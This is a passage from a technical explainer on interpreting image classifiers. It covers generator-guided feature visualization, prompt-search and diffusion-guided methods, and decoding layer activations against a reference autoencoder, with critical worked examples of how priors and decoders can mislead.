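| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

Cups and joysticks have almost the same share of standard views, so this share can't be the whole explanation. If the original bus class had about 1,300 photographs, the new class used only 26 of them (2%), and the rest of the new class must have been modified copies. A unit trained on so few views may also be easier to draw than most.

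The researchers also checked whether the generator was copying photographs. They compared synthesised images with the nearest training photographs of the same class, both by pixels and by CaffeNet's activations, and found no sign of copying.

### Sampling images instead of finding the best one

With a generator's help, a researcher can look for a whole range of images that activate a unit. Zhou and colleagues describe the range they want with the formula introduced earlier, written here in full:

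$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

As before, *p* is the image prior, *s* is the activation and β sets the weight of the activation. *Z*(β) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice the prior comes from a diffusion model, a generator that starts with random noise and removes it in steps.

Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p*, written KL(*q* ‖ *p*). The divergence is the average of log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) over images *x* drawn from *q*. It is zero if *q* and *p* are the same, and large if *q* often produces images that are rare under *p*.

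If two images are equally likely under the prior and have activations of 3 and 5, the second is 1.2 times as likely to appear as the first when β is 0.1, 7.4 times as likely when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 5. A high activation can also make up for an unnatural appearance. An image that is a million times less likely than another under the prior is just as likely to appear if its activation is higher by 13.8/β, which is 13.8 when β is 1 and 1.4 when β is 10.

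A very small β therefore gives ordinary pictures, and a very large one gives only the most strongly activating images that the prior allows. Since a diffusion model usually assigns even speckle a tiny probability, noise can return when β is large enough.

Zhou and colleagues measured this shift for one feature of DINOv3, an image network from Meta that learned without labels. They generated 2,000 images at each of several strengths and compared them with images from the diffusion model alone, using a distance between sets of images called KID:

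| Average activation | KID from unguided images |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (no guidance) | 0.32 |
| 6.17 | 29.7 |
| 10.28 | 49.5 |
| 16.17 | 64.7 |

Activation strength can also change what the images appear to show. For another feature, samples with low activations contained green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. Samples with high activations reliably contained a tennis ball, in varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the high-activation samples would probably conclude that the feature detects balls and miss its connection to the court.

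Sampling also avoids a problem with looking for a single best image. Activation maximization with a regulariser finds the peak of a distribution, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the peak can be very untypical when an image has many pixels. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in an image comes independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most likely single image is all zeros, which is plain grey if zero stands for grey, but almost every random draw is coarse static with a norm near 388.

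### The two linear classifiers with a matching prior

The linear classifiers from earlier make it possible to work out what this kind of sampling does. Suppose that the prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much each input varies and how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. If the activation is the weighted sum *w*ᵀ*x*, then

$$q_\beta(x) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + \beta\, w^{\top}x\right)$$

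Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution with the same covariance, whose mean has moved to

$$\mu + \beta\,\Sigma w$$

The images therefore shift in the direction Σ*w*, whereas a search over pixels follows *w* itself.

In the first example, the classifier has a weight of 0.5 for the coarse pattern and 20 for the fine one. Across both classes together, the patterns have variances of 5 and 0.02 and a covariance of 0.1, which gives

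$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 \\ 0.45 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The images now differ from the average image in the same way that the two classes differ from each other. This difference is also the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues compute, because Σ*w* lists the covariance of each input with the score.

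A viewer would see the coarse pattern, which makes the class visible, become stronger and would probably conclude that the classifier relies on it. The viewer would not see how much the classifier relies on the fine pattern, which causes 80% of the rise in the score (20 × 0.45 = 9, against 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 for the coarse pattern) but makes up only 1% of the change by squared norm.

In the heartbeat example, the inputs are *x*₁ = *s* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, and the classifier subtracts the second from the first. Here

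$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average of *x*₁ rises and the average of *x*₂ does not change. These averages don't show that the classifier subtracts *x*₂, even though it would be far less accurate if it didn't.

A more accurate prior would not help. In that example the signal *s* is always 1 or −1, and the classifier's score is *s*. With the true distribution as the prior, increasing β only changes how often each class appears, and the heartbeat varies as much as before. The class with the higher score makes up 50% of the samples when β is 0, 88% when β is 1 and 98% when β is 2. When β is high, the samples are ordinary recordings of that class. Any other classifier with the same scores on real recordings would give the same result, even if it reacted very differently to unusual ones.

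Someone who knew Σ exactly could recover the weights by multiplying the shift by Σ⁻¹, but a person can't do this by looking at a picture.

The GAN search has a similar effect. Suppose the generator is linear, *G*(*y*) = *Ay*, and *AA*ᵀ = Σ, so that codes with independent entries of variance 1 produce images with the right covariance. A gradient step changes the code by ε*A*ᵀ*w* and therefore the image by εΣ*w*. A penalty λ‖*y*‖² on the code also changes the best image, to Σ*w*/(2λ), whereas the Fourier search changed only the path to the best image.

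Deep networks are not linear and photographs do not follow a normal distribution, so these results won't apply to them exactly. Still, a strong prior can hide a pattern, even one the classifier relies on heavily, because the pattern varies little in real photographs.

### Searching for a prompt

A text-to-image model is a generator that takes a written description, or prompt, as well as random noise. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search for a prompt whose images activate a chosen unit:

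$$t^* = \arg\max_t\; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\,a(G(z,t))\,\right]$$

Here *t* is the prompt and *z* is the random noise from which the diffusion model starts. For a class, they instead minimise the classifier's error on that class. They draw new noise at every optimisation step, because a prompt adjusted to one fixed *z* would no longer give varied images. They also use a diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps, since the gradient has to pass back through all of them.

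The model represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers. DiffExplainer adjusts these numbers directly, so the result may not match any real word. A researcher can keep other parts of the prompt fixed, for example by starting it with "the shape of" to explore which shapes activate a unit.

Using a classifier trained to resist small changes, the method produced a wood pattern with no padlock for "padlock". Perhaps many training photographs showed padlocks on wooden doors. A text-to-image model can surely draw a padlock, so inability is unlikely to explain why it is missing. Testing the classifier on photographs of bare wood would show whether it makes the same mistake on real pictures.

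Pennisi and colleagues also automate the search for misleading features. For each feature, they generate ten images in which the classifier must also recognise the target class. A second model then marks the pixels that belong to the object. If the object covers too little of the images on average, they call the feature spurious, meaning it is not part of the object. This rule assumes the generator can draw the object well. If the second model doesn't recognise a badly drawn object, the rule could label a feature as spurious even though it is part of the object.

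One criticism of the earlier GAN method is that it restricts the search to images like those the GAN learned from, which could hide new biases. A text-to-image model has learned from a much wider range of images, but those images still limit what it can generate.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires the prompt to consist of real words. BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills in the blanks in a sentence, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates an image from the completed sentence. The search adjusts an extra input to BERT so that BERT fills the blanks with words whose images activate the unit more. In early tests, the gradient was often too weak by the time it reached this input, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second objective that favours the words with the best average results so far.

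A person can read the resulting prompt, but real words describe some features better than others. In a study, 100 people compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heatmaps showing which areas of photographs activated a feature. They preferred DEXTER's images for similarity in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's for similarity in shape, texture and colour.

Zhou and colleagues prove that using prompts has a cost. Let *r* be the distribution of images that some prompt produces, and suppose that its average activation is at least as high as that of *q*. Then

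$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

The images from the prompt are further from the prior than those from *q*, by at least the divergence of *r* from *q*. This gap is small for a unit that represents a nameable object, such as a school bus, but it can be large for a unit that responds to a particular texture or to several unrelated things. No ordinary caption describes stripes that are slightly stronger than usual, so a prompt is a poor way to find the fine pattern in the linear example.

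In one test on a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to DEXTER's restriction to real words, but they report this figure for a single feature, and DEXTER's difficult search may also have contributed. A convincing picture with a high activation can mislead people more than this failure, which is easy to detect from the low activation.

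### Guiding the diffusion model with the activation

Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompts and starts with random noise. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the finished image, and EnergyDPS measures the unit's activation for that estimate. It then calculates how to change the current noisy image to raise the activation, and adds this change to the usual noise removal.

EnergyDPS only approximates *q*. Exact sampling would need a correction at every noise level, which normally can't be computed, so EnergyDPS uses the gradient at the estimated image instead. In the DINOv3 experiments, Zhou and colleagues also switched off the guidance whenever the activation exceeded a set limit. This prevents extreme activations, but the images then follow a modified version of *q*.

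They studied features that a relative of the sparse autoencoder had extracted from a middle layer of DINOv3. For 100 random features, they compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency, and with DiffExplainer. They adjusted each method so that its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four photographs that activated it most. Raters saw four images at a time without being told which method had made them, described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

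| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Rating by GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Rating by Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| QualiCLIP (image quality) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM (image quality) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |

Matching the activations makes this a fairer comparison than most, because no method could get clearer images by activating the feature less. But only four people took part, and although all of them rated EnergyDPS highest, their scores varied widely. One gave MACO an average of 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. Averaging the four people's scores that Zhou and colleagues list gives 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88 for the three methods, slightly different from the human ratings in their main results.

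A high rating means that the images seem to share something recognisable, but the feature may be responding to something other than what the rater noticed. The two quality scores are even weaker evidence of what the feature responds to, because they are based on an image's appearance, without using DINOv3, and tend to be higher for realistic images.

Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, which is a poor source of images for features that respond to candles or tennis courts. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and NRQM stayed almost the same, so both were still higher than MACO's. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort explanations, but they also inadvertently showed that these scores would not reflect most of the distortion.

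Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that the generator doesn't make everything look meaningful. They used EnergyDPS on 100 random neurons and 100 random features, and GPT-5.4 rated the images. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24. Ratings were above 2.5 for 74% of the features but only 28% of the neurons. The method and the diffusion model were the same for both, so the difference must depend on what the images had to activate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that single neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

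A prior based on natural images can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. Matching the activations does not solve this, because two quite different images can activate a feature equally.

### Poor drawing and invented detail

A generator can mislead a viewer by drawing something badly or by adding something that the unit doesn't need.

The 2016 GAN generated poor human and animal faces, so an image for a unit that responds to faces could look distorted even if the unit responds most to normal faces, as in the example from the manifesto by Longo and colleagues.

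*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* describes another drawing fault. Its method searches over the compressed image codes that Stable Diffusion uses, and a decoder turns the best code into a picture. Most numbers in these codes lie between −3 and 3. The search can easily go beyond that range, where the decoder has had little training, and the picture comes out oversaturated and overexposed. Garish colours are therefore weak evidence of what the feature responds to. The researchers added a penalty on values outside the range to reduce the problem.

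The starting image can also leave traces in the result. In that study, searches that started from random noise produced only noise, so the researchers started from a picture they call the prior. The diffusion model had generated this picture while they artificially strengthened the chosen feature, a procedure known as steering.

They examined one feature at three stages of the diffusion process. At two stages, the search produced clear human figures, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4. At the third, the activation reached only 1.8, and the images were plain and resembled the starting picture. Someone who saw only these images might have concluded that the feature responds to plain surfaces, when the search had barely changed the starting picture.

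The random starting noise can cause a similar mistake. While the researchers were choosing how strongly to steer, the image for one channel showed a house-like shape. The same shape appeared for unrelated channels whenever the starting noise was the same, so the channel was not its source. Comparing images for different units made from the same noise is an easy test that would catch many such cases.

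Another feature gave a more convincing result. Searches on it produced strokes running from top left to bottom right at every stage examined, while the steered pictures showed no consistent diagonal. The strokes therefore can't simply be left over from the starting picture. Real images that activated the feature had varied subjects but also shared a diagonal layout. However, the study covers only one layer of one model, and the researchers judged the images by eye.

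Invented detail is harder to notice because it looks realistic. The 2016 team suggested that if an image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But their generator had learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

The formula for *q* has the same problem, even with a perfect prior. Suppose that the amounts of lawn mower and grass in a picture each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A classifier that looks only at the mower has the weights (1, 0), and

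$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The images contain almost as much extra grass as extra mower, although the classifier ignores grass completely. The prior adds the grass, whereas in the heartbeat example it hid an input that the classifier uses.

Zhou and colleagues showed that images with very different content can produce roughly the same activation. They guided the diffusion model towards both a DINOv3 feature and a caption about a great white shark. In the four images they show, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the score for matching the caption rose from 4.2 to 40.8. In a second version, they guided the images towards a reference photograph and got closer and closer copies of it with roughly the same activation.

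They present these results as a warning against adding an outside goal to an explanation. But the results also show that very different pictures can activate the feature about equally. Without a caption or a reference photograph, the diffusion model's prior largely determines the aspects of the picture that the activation doesn't constrain.

Generating several images with different random noise is a partial check on which details matter. If a detail comes and goes while the activation stays the same, the unit probably doesn't need it. But grass might appear in every image of a lawn mower because the generator has learned that the two go together. A more direct test is to replace the grass with bare concrete and measure the activation again. If the activation stays the same, the unit didn't need the grass in that image. If it falls, the unit may respond to grass, or the edit may have left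 artefacts that lower the activation.

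## Decoding a layer's activations and comparing with a reference autoencoder

A viewer can compare a decoded image of a handbag with the original photograph to see whether a pattern is missing. If one is, the layer may have discarded it, or the decoder may have failed to draw it. Schneider and Vlachos try to distinguish these cases with a reference autoencoder, a test that the 2023 manifesto recommends.

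### Why decoded images are blurred

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. Each decoder *D* received the layer's activations *h* and learned to make the squared difference between its image and the original photograph *x* as small as possible on average. The best decoder for this purpose is

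$$D(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid h\,]$$

which is the average of all natural images that could have produced these activations, weighted by how common they are.

For example, suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of the compatible images and white (1) in the other half. The decoder's average squared error is 0.5 if it always returns 0 or always returns 1, but 0.25 if it always returns 0.5. Training therefore favours grey, even though no compatible image has a grey pixel there. Similarly, a sharp edge that is equally likely to be at any of four neighbouring positions becomes a ramp with the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

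With a good decoder, blur therefore shows what the layer's activations don't determine about the image. When Schneider and Vlachos decoded only about 2% of the neurons in a late layer, some of the images were faint overlays of sneakers and trousers, because those few activations didn't distinguish the two. But a decoder that is too small or poorly trained also produces blur, whatever the layer contains.

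A clear detail in a decoded image does not have to come from the layer either. Dosovitskiy and Brox also decoded hand-designed image features computed from greyscale pictures. Their decoder still coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly in many cases, because it had learned from its training photographs which colours usually go with which shapes. It left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

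### Three images side by side

Schneider and Vlachos call their method ClaDec, short for classifier-decoder. They freeze the classifier's parameters while training the decoder. They also train a reference autoencoder that has the same architecture as the classifier's layers and the decoder combined, but they train its encoder and decoder together. The explanation consists of the original image, the image decoded from the classifier's activations and the reference autoencoder's reconstruction.

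For an image *x* with the correct class *y*, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{ClaDec}} = (1-\alpha)\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_{C,i})^2 + \alpha\,\ell\big(C(\hat{x}_C),\, y\big)$$

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_{R,i})^2$$

Here *x̂*_C is the image decoded from the classifier, *x̂*_R is the reference image, the sums run over pixels, and ℓ is the classifier *C*'s error on the decoded image. In the basic method α is 0, so both decoders minimise squared error.

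Schneider and Vlachos attribute a difference from the original image to the classifier only if the reference image does not share it. In their handbag examples, neither decoded image had detailed textures, so the decoder could have caused that loss. The reference reproduced each bag's grey tones but the image decoded from the classifier's activations did not, so they concluded that the classifier does not rely on grey tones.

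Schneider and Vlachos described their conference paper as the first to point out that artefacts from a decoder could lead to wrong conclusions about a classifier. However, Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained autoencoders with AlexNet's architecture. They treated the autoencoder's reconstruction quality as an upper limit, and the gap between it and AlexNet's as an estimate of what AlexNet loses because it learned to classify. Even the autoencoder did poorly on the first layer, which has a stride of 4 followed by max pooling, so the blur there comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned about objects.

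Raising α above 0 makes the decoder favour images that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Schneider and Vlachos tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each value of α they trained a new classifier on the decoded images and measured its accuracy:

| α | Squared error | Accuracy of a new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% |
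| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% |

(The table in the conference paper lists the α values the wrong way round.) Schneider and Vlachos take the higher accuracy as a sign of greater faithfulness. But at α = 1, a new network learned as well from the images as from any others, even though people could not recognise anything in them. Accuracy evidently reflects patterns that only a network can use, like the faint changes in the relabelled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues.

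### An example with one hidden unit

To motivate the comparison, Schneider and Vlachos use a linear encoder that reduces an image to a single number, *y* = *E*·*x*, and a linear decoder that returns *R*·*y*. The reference may choose both *E* and *R*:

$$\min_{R,E}\ \|x - R\,(E\cdot x)\|^2$$

The reference autoencoder's best encoder keeps the direction in which the images vary most. For the classifier, the task has already fixed *E*, so only *R* can change. The overall reconstruction is then usually worse than the reference's, but an attribute that matters for the task may be reconstructed more accurately.

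The classifier with weights of 0.5 for the coarse pattern and 20 for the fine one fits this description. These are the shares of each pattern's variance that the best decoders recover:

| | Reference | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse pattern | almost 100% | 36% |
| Fine pattern | 10% | 90% |

Comparing these numbers correctly shows that the classifier retains the fine pattern best. But a viewer of the pictures would mainly see that the classifier's version has lost much of the coarse pattern.

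The heartbeat example is more of a problem, because its classifier keeps only the signal *s*. From *s* alone, the best decoder returns *s* for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, which contains only the disturbance. The reference recovers 93% of the variance of *x*₂, so the rule correctly attributes its absence to the classifier, whose unit has discarded *x*₂. But Schneider and Vlachos also treat omitted concepts as irrelevant to the classification, which can be wrong when earlier layers needed something that the decoded layer no longer contains. This classifier needs *x*₂ to cancel the disturbance.

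### Training new classifiers on the decoded images

Schneider and Vlachos argue that a faithful explanation of a good classifier should help another network with the same task. They therefore trained one new classifier on images decoded from the original classifier and another on reference images. The main results are for CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. They used two architectures, a version of VGG, which is a plain stack of convolutions, and a small ResNet:

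| Decoded layer | VGG, classifier | VGG, reference | ResNet, classifier | ResNet, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 31% | 37% | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| Second to last | 41% | 37% | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| Third to last | 43% | 37% | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| Fourth to last | 48% | 41% | 60.7% | 59.2% |
| Fifth to last | 49% | 43% | 60.4% | 60.5% |

For most layers, images decoded from the classifier give higher accuracy than those from the reference autoencoder, even though they are usually less similar to the originals. At the last layer, the autoencoder's images give higher accuracy for both architectures. They also do so on Fashion-MNIST, with 91.7% against 90.5% for VGG and 92.2% against 91.6% for ResNet. On MNIST, the classifier's images still give higher accuracy at the last layer.

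The conference paper reported the opposite for the last layer on Fashion-MNIST, with 89% against 83% in favour of the classifier's images. It used a smaller VGG and trained the classifiers differently, so the result seems to depend on such choices. Schneider and Vlachos suggest that the last layer has few active neurons and gives blurred or stereotyped images.

The last-layer result also shows that a decoded image can lose information that the layer contains. The original VGG classifier, which picks the class with the largest of that layer's 100 activations, was right on more than 45% of the test photographs. A new classifier trained on images decoded from those activations reached only 31%. Some of the shortfall may come from training the new classifier, but the class was much harder to recover from the decoded images than from the activations.

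Schneider and Vlachos also covered different squares of each photograph and measured how much the decoded image changed. On Fashion-MNIST, using images decoded from VGG's last layer, the classifier's accuracy was 78% when they covered the square that changed the decoded image most, and 91% when they covered the square that changed it least. Changes in the decoded image therefore track something the classifier needs. For earlier layers of the ResNet, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared, because the decoded image there mostly copies the input and changes most where the covering square contrasts with the photograph.

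Schneider and Vlachos asked 59 people to compare Fashion-MNIST pictures with versions decoded from VGG's second-to-last layer and describe what the AI had kept or changed. The researchers judged 98% of the 295 answers valid. Two thirds of the answers mentioned shape, and about a quarter mentioned pattern or texture. However, the participants never saw the reference images, and the instructions had already mentioned shape, texture and grey tone. The study shows that people can describe differences between two pictures, but it didn't test whether they can tell the decoder's faults from the classifier's, or whether the classifier ignores what they listed as missing.

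### Hard to decode or absent

The reference autoencoder has an advantage over the classifier's layer even when both retain the same information, because its encoder trains together with its decoder and learns to arrange information in a form the decoder can use. The classifier's training doesn't reward this. A detail that appears only in the reference autoencoder's reconstruction may therefore be absent from the classifier's layer, or present in a form that the layer's decoder did not learn to use.

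Schneider and Vlachos tested an untrained classifier on Fashion-MNIST. Images decoded from the network with random weights had a squared error of 5.4, compared with 3.3 for the reference autoencoder. After 64 rounds of training, the classifier's error was 6.1, so about three quarters of the final gap was present before the network had learned anything. An untrained copy of the classifier would make a useful second reference, since a difference that also appears with random weights is weak evidence of what the classifier has learned.

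A stronger decoder can also recover details that a weaker one misses. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues used a GAN to decode the 1,000 logits of ImageNet classifiers. They compared it with an older decoder from *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), retrained on the same logits. Four people judged 64 pairs and found the new images closer to the originals 87.5% of the time. An automatic similarity score slightly favoured the older decoder, but that decoder had been trained on a very similar score. Because both decoders used the same logits, missing information alone can't explain the older decoder's blurred rabbits and indistinct dogs.

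The two groups also interpret mistakes differently. In Schneider and Vlachos's images, a misclassified sandal gradually turned into a sneaker from layer to layer, and a 9 turned into a 7. Teterwak and colleagues found that misclassified photographs were reconstructed about as faithfully as correctly classified ones, and concluded that the errors came from badly placed class boundaries rather than from a poor representation of the picture. They used much larger networks and showed these results mainly for one trained to resist small changes, so both accounts could be right for their own networks. Still, the sandal could turn into a sneaker because the decoder produces a typical member of whichever class the activations favour.

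However, realistic images are not necessarily more faithful. When Teterwak and colleagues fed their reconstructions back into the robust classifier, it correctly classified only 54% of those whose originals it had classified correctly. The reconstructions looked right to people but often lacked something the classifier used to identify the class.

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) give further evidence in *Readout Representation* that layers retain more than a decoder may show. They added noise to a layer's activations, then searched for an image that would reproduce the noisy values. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, the resulting image still correlated above 0.9 with the original when the noisy activations correlated at only 0.3 with the true ones. These layers evidently store the picture with a lot of redundancy, so a poor image decoded from one of them is probably due to the decoder.

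*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* measures how much information features hold by how well the image can be reconstructed from them. A close reconstruction is fairly good evidence that the features hold the information, as long as the decoder isn't filling in the details itself. The paper also rotates the feature vectors and gets systematic colour shifts in the decoded image, which indicates that the decoder takes the colour from the features. A poor reconstruction is much weaker evidence that information is missing.

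Information that a layer retains may play no part in the decision. Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple and could recover the new colours from AlexNet's last layer. The quality of their reconstructions hardly depended on the five highest logits. Most of the information about the picture was in the small differences between the remaining logits.

### The girl whose hair and skin changed

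Schneider and Vlachos's ResNet misclassified a CIFAR-100 photograph of a Black girl with fluffy hair. In images decoded from successive layers, her hair first changed to a style more common in the training data. One layer later her skin became lighter, and the image from the last layer showed a white woman. The reference images did not change this way. Schneider and Vlachos concluded that the classifier does not use less common looks, such as fluffy hair, to identify a person.

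That may be so, but the decoder's own training could produce the same change. Suppose that 95% of the training images of people have one look and 5% another, and that a layer's activations are four times as likely for a person with the rarer look. The probability of the rarer look is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 4}{0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

A decoder trained on squared error returns an image that is 83% the common look, even though the activations are evidence for the rarer one. The change in the picture shows only that the evidence in the layer was too weak, or too hard for the decoder to read, to outweigh the frequencies in the training data. Comparing with the reference autoencoder does not rule this out, because the autoencoder's activations preserve the picture well enough to leave little doubt about which look is correct.

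Retraining the decoder on images in which both looks are equally common would help separate the explanations. In the example, the probability of the rarer look would rise to 80%. If the decoder then reproduced the girl's appearance, the layer must have retained information about it. To find out whether that information affects the classification, a researcher could change only the hair or skin colour in the photograph and compare the logits.

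### Drawing many images from the same activations

A squared-error decoder hides the difference between a detail that is always grey and one that is black half the time and white the other half. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, avoid this by drawing many separate images. They train a diffusion model *g* that receives a photograph with added noise ε, together with the activations *h* that the clean photograph produced, and has to predict the noise:

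$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\,\|g(x+\epsilon,\,h) - \epsilon\|^2$$

One way to explain a photograph is to keep its activations fixed and start the diffusion model from different random noise each time. Each image is sharp, and the average of many would look roughly like the output of a squared-error decoder. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same method and states that qualities shared by all the images come from the activations, while those that vary must come from the generator because the activations don't contain them.

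Bordes and colleagues compared 50-layer ResNets trained with and without labels. Images decoded from the network trained without labels kept the animal's pose and size and much of the background. Images decoded from the network trained with labels varied far more, as if that network had discarded the background.

Bordes and colleagues also checked how well the generated images matched the activations. They fed each image back into the network and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their activations were to the image's. The original photograph's average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four networks trained without labels, and 5.65 for the network trained with labels. They explain that training with labels gives all members of a class similar activations, so a small error can change the ranking. Even so, some of the variation in the background may come from the diffusion model following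 the label-trained network's activations less closely.

In one of their controls, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet could not reproduce colour-coded maps of street scenes from a network's activations. When they trained the diffusion model on such maps instead and left the network unchanged, the reconstructions almost matched the originals. The activations therefore contained the information, and the earlier failure came from the generator. Retraining the decoder for the girl's photograph was the same kind of test.

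A feature that stays the same across reconstructions is not always encoded in the logits, because the generator may supply it. When Teterwak and colleagues varied the random input of their GAN, the images often flipped from left to right but never upside down. The logits may encode which way is up, but a generator trained on photographs would draw upright dogs even if they didn't. When the researchers rotated the original photographs by 90 degrees, the reconstructed animals were badly distorted, so the classifier, the decoder or both depended on the usual orientation. The researchers also warn that a GAN may not show subtle variation that it never learned to produce.

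A more informative test is to change the photograph and see whether the generated images change in the same way. Bordes and colleagues zoomed in and out, removed the colour and shifted the picture vertically. The generated images reflected the changes in scale and colour but not the vertical shifts. A generator's bias towards coloured images could not explain why it produced grey ones when the photograph was grey, so the activations must have contained information about colour.

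Bordes and colleagues also made small adversarial changes to a photograph of a dog so that the network trained with labels classified it as a lion. The photograph still looked like a dog, but the images generated from its activations showed lions. These images correctly reflected the change in the activations but did not show its cause, a pattern too faint to see. Someone who saw only the generated images might search the photograph for lion-like features such as a mane.

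## Testing whether a synthesised image is processed like a natural one

To explain how a classifier recognises cats in photographs, a synthesised image for "cat" should activate much the same units throughout the network as cat photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Don't trust your eyes* and found that images from a widely used method fail the test in most layers.

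### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check uses units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes of Inception-V1, an early Google classifier, and synthesised ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They also took ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and recorded the activations in 138 layers and sublayers.

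For each pair of images, they computed Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. If a layer has *n* activations with no ties, and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of the *i*-th activation, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a cat photograph gives five units the activations 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1, and a synthesised cat gives them 80, 10, 50, 3 and 20. The units rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the photograph and 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 for the synthesised cat, so the rank correlation is 0.5. The synthesised cat's much larger activations do not lower the correlation.

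A correlation of 0.5 means little by itself, since photographs of unrelated things also produce partly similar activations. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the averages for each layer:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthesised}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here ρ_synthesised is the average over pairs of a synthesised image and a photograph of its class, ρ_same is the average over pairs of photographs of the same class, and ρ_different is the average over pairs of photographs of different classes. If these averages are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the score is 0.1. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used a sample of the pairs.

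The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. In many of the earlier layers, the activations for a cat photograph were no closer to those for a synthesised cat than to those for an aeroplane or a pizza. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. They are more concerned about differences in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. The rise near the end of the network is weak evidence of natural processing, because the search directly raises the class's logit and so must produce some of the right activations there.

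### Reasons for a low or high score

The scores may be low because synthesised images are unlike the photographs the network learned from. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with two other sets of photographs, one with the same classes as ImageNet but harder for standard classifiers, and one with only classes that ImageNet lacks. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled each other more than the synthesised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

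Unfamiliar subjects alone therefore cannot explain the result, but unnatural texture might. All the photographs in this control have roughly natural textures, unlike many synthesised images. A further control would be to add speckle or fine stripes to cat photographs and measure how far their scores fall. If a little speckle brought the score close to 0, a low score would be poor evidence that the network represents a cat differently from how the synthesised image shows it.

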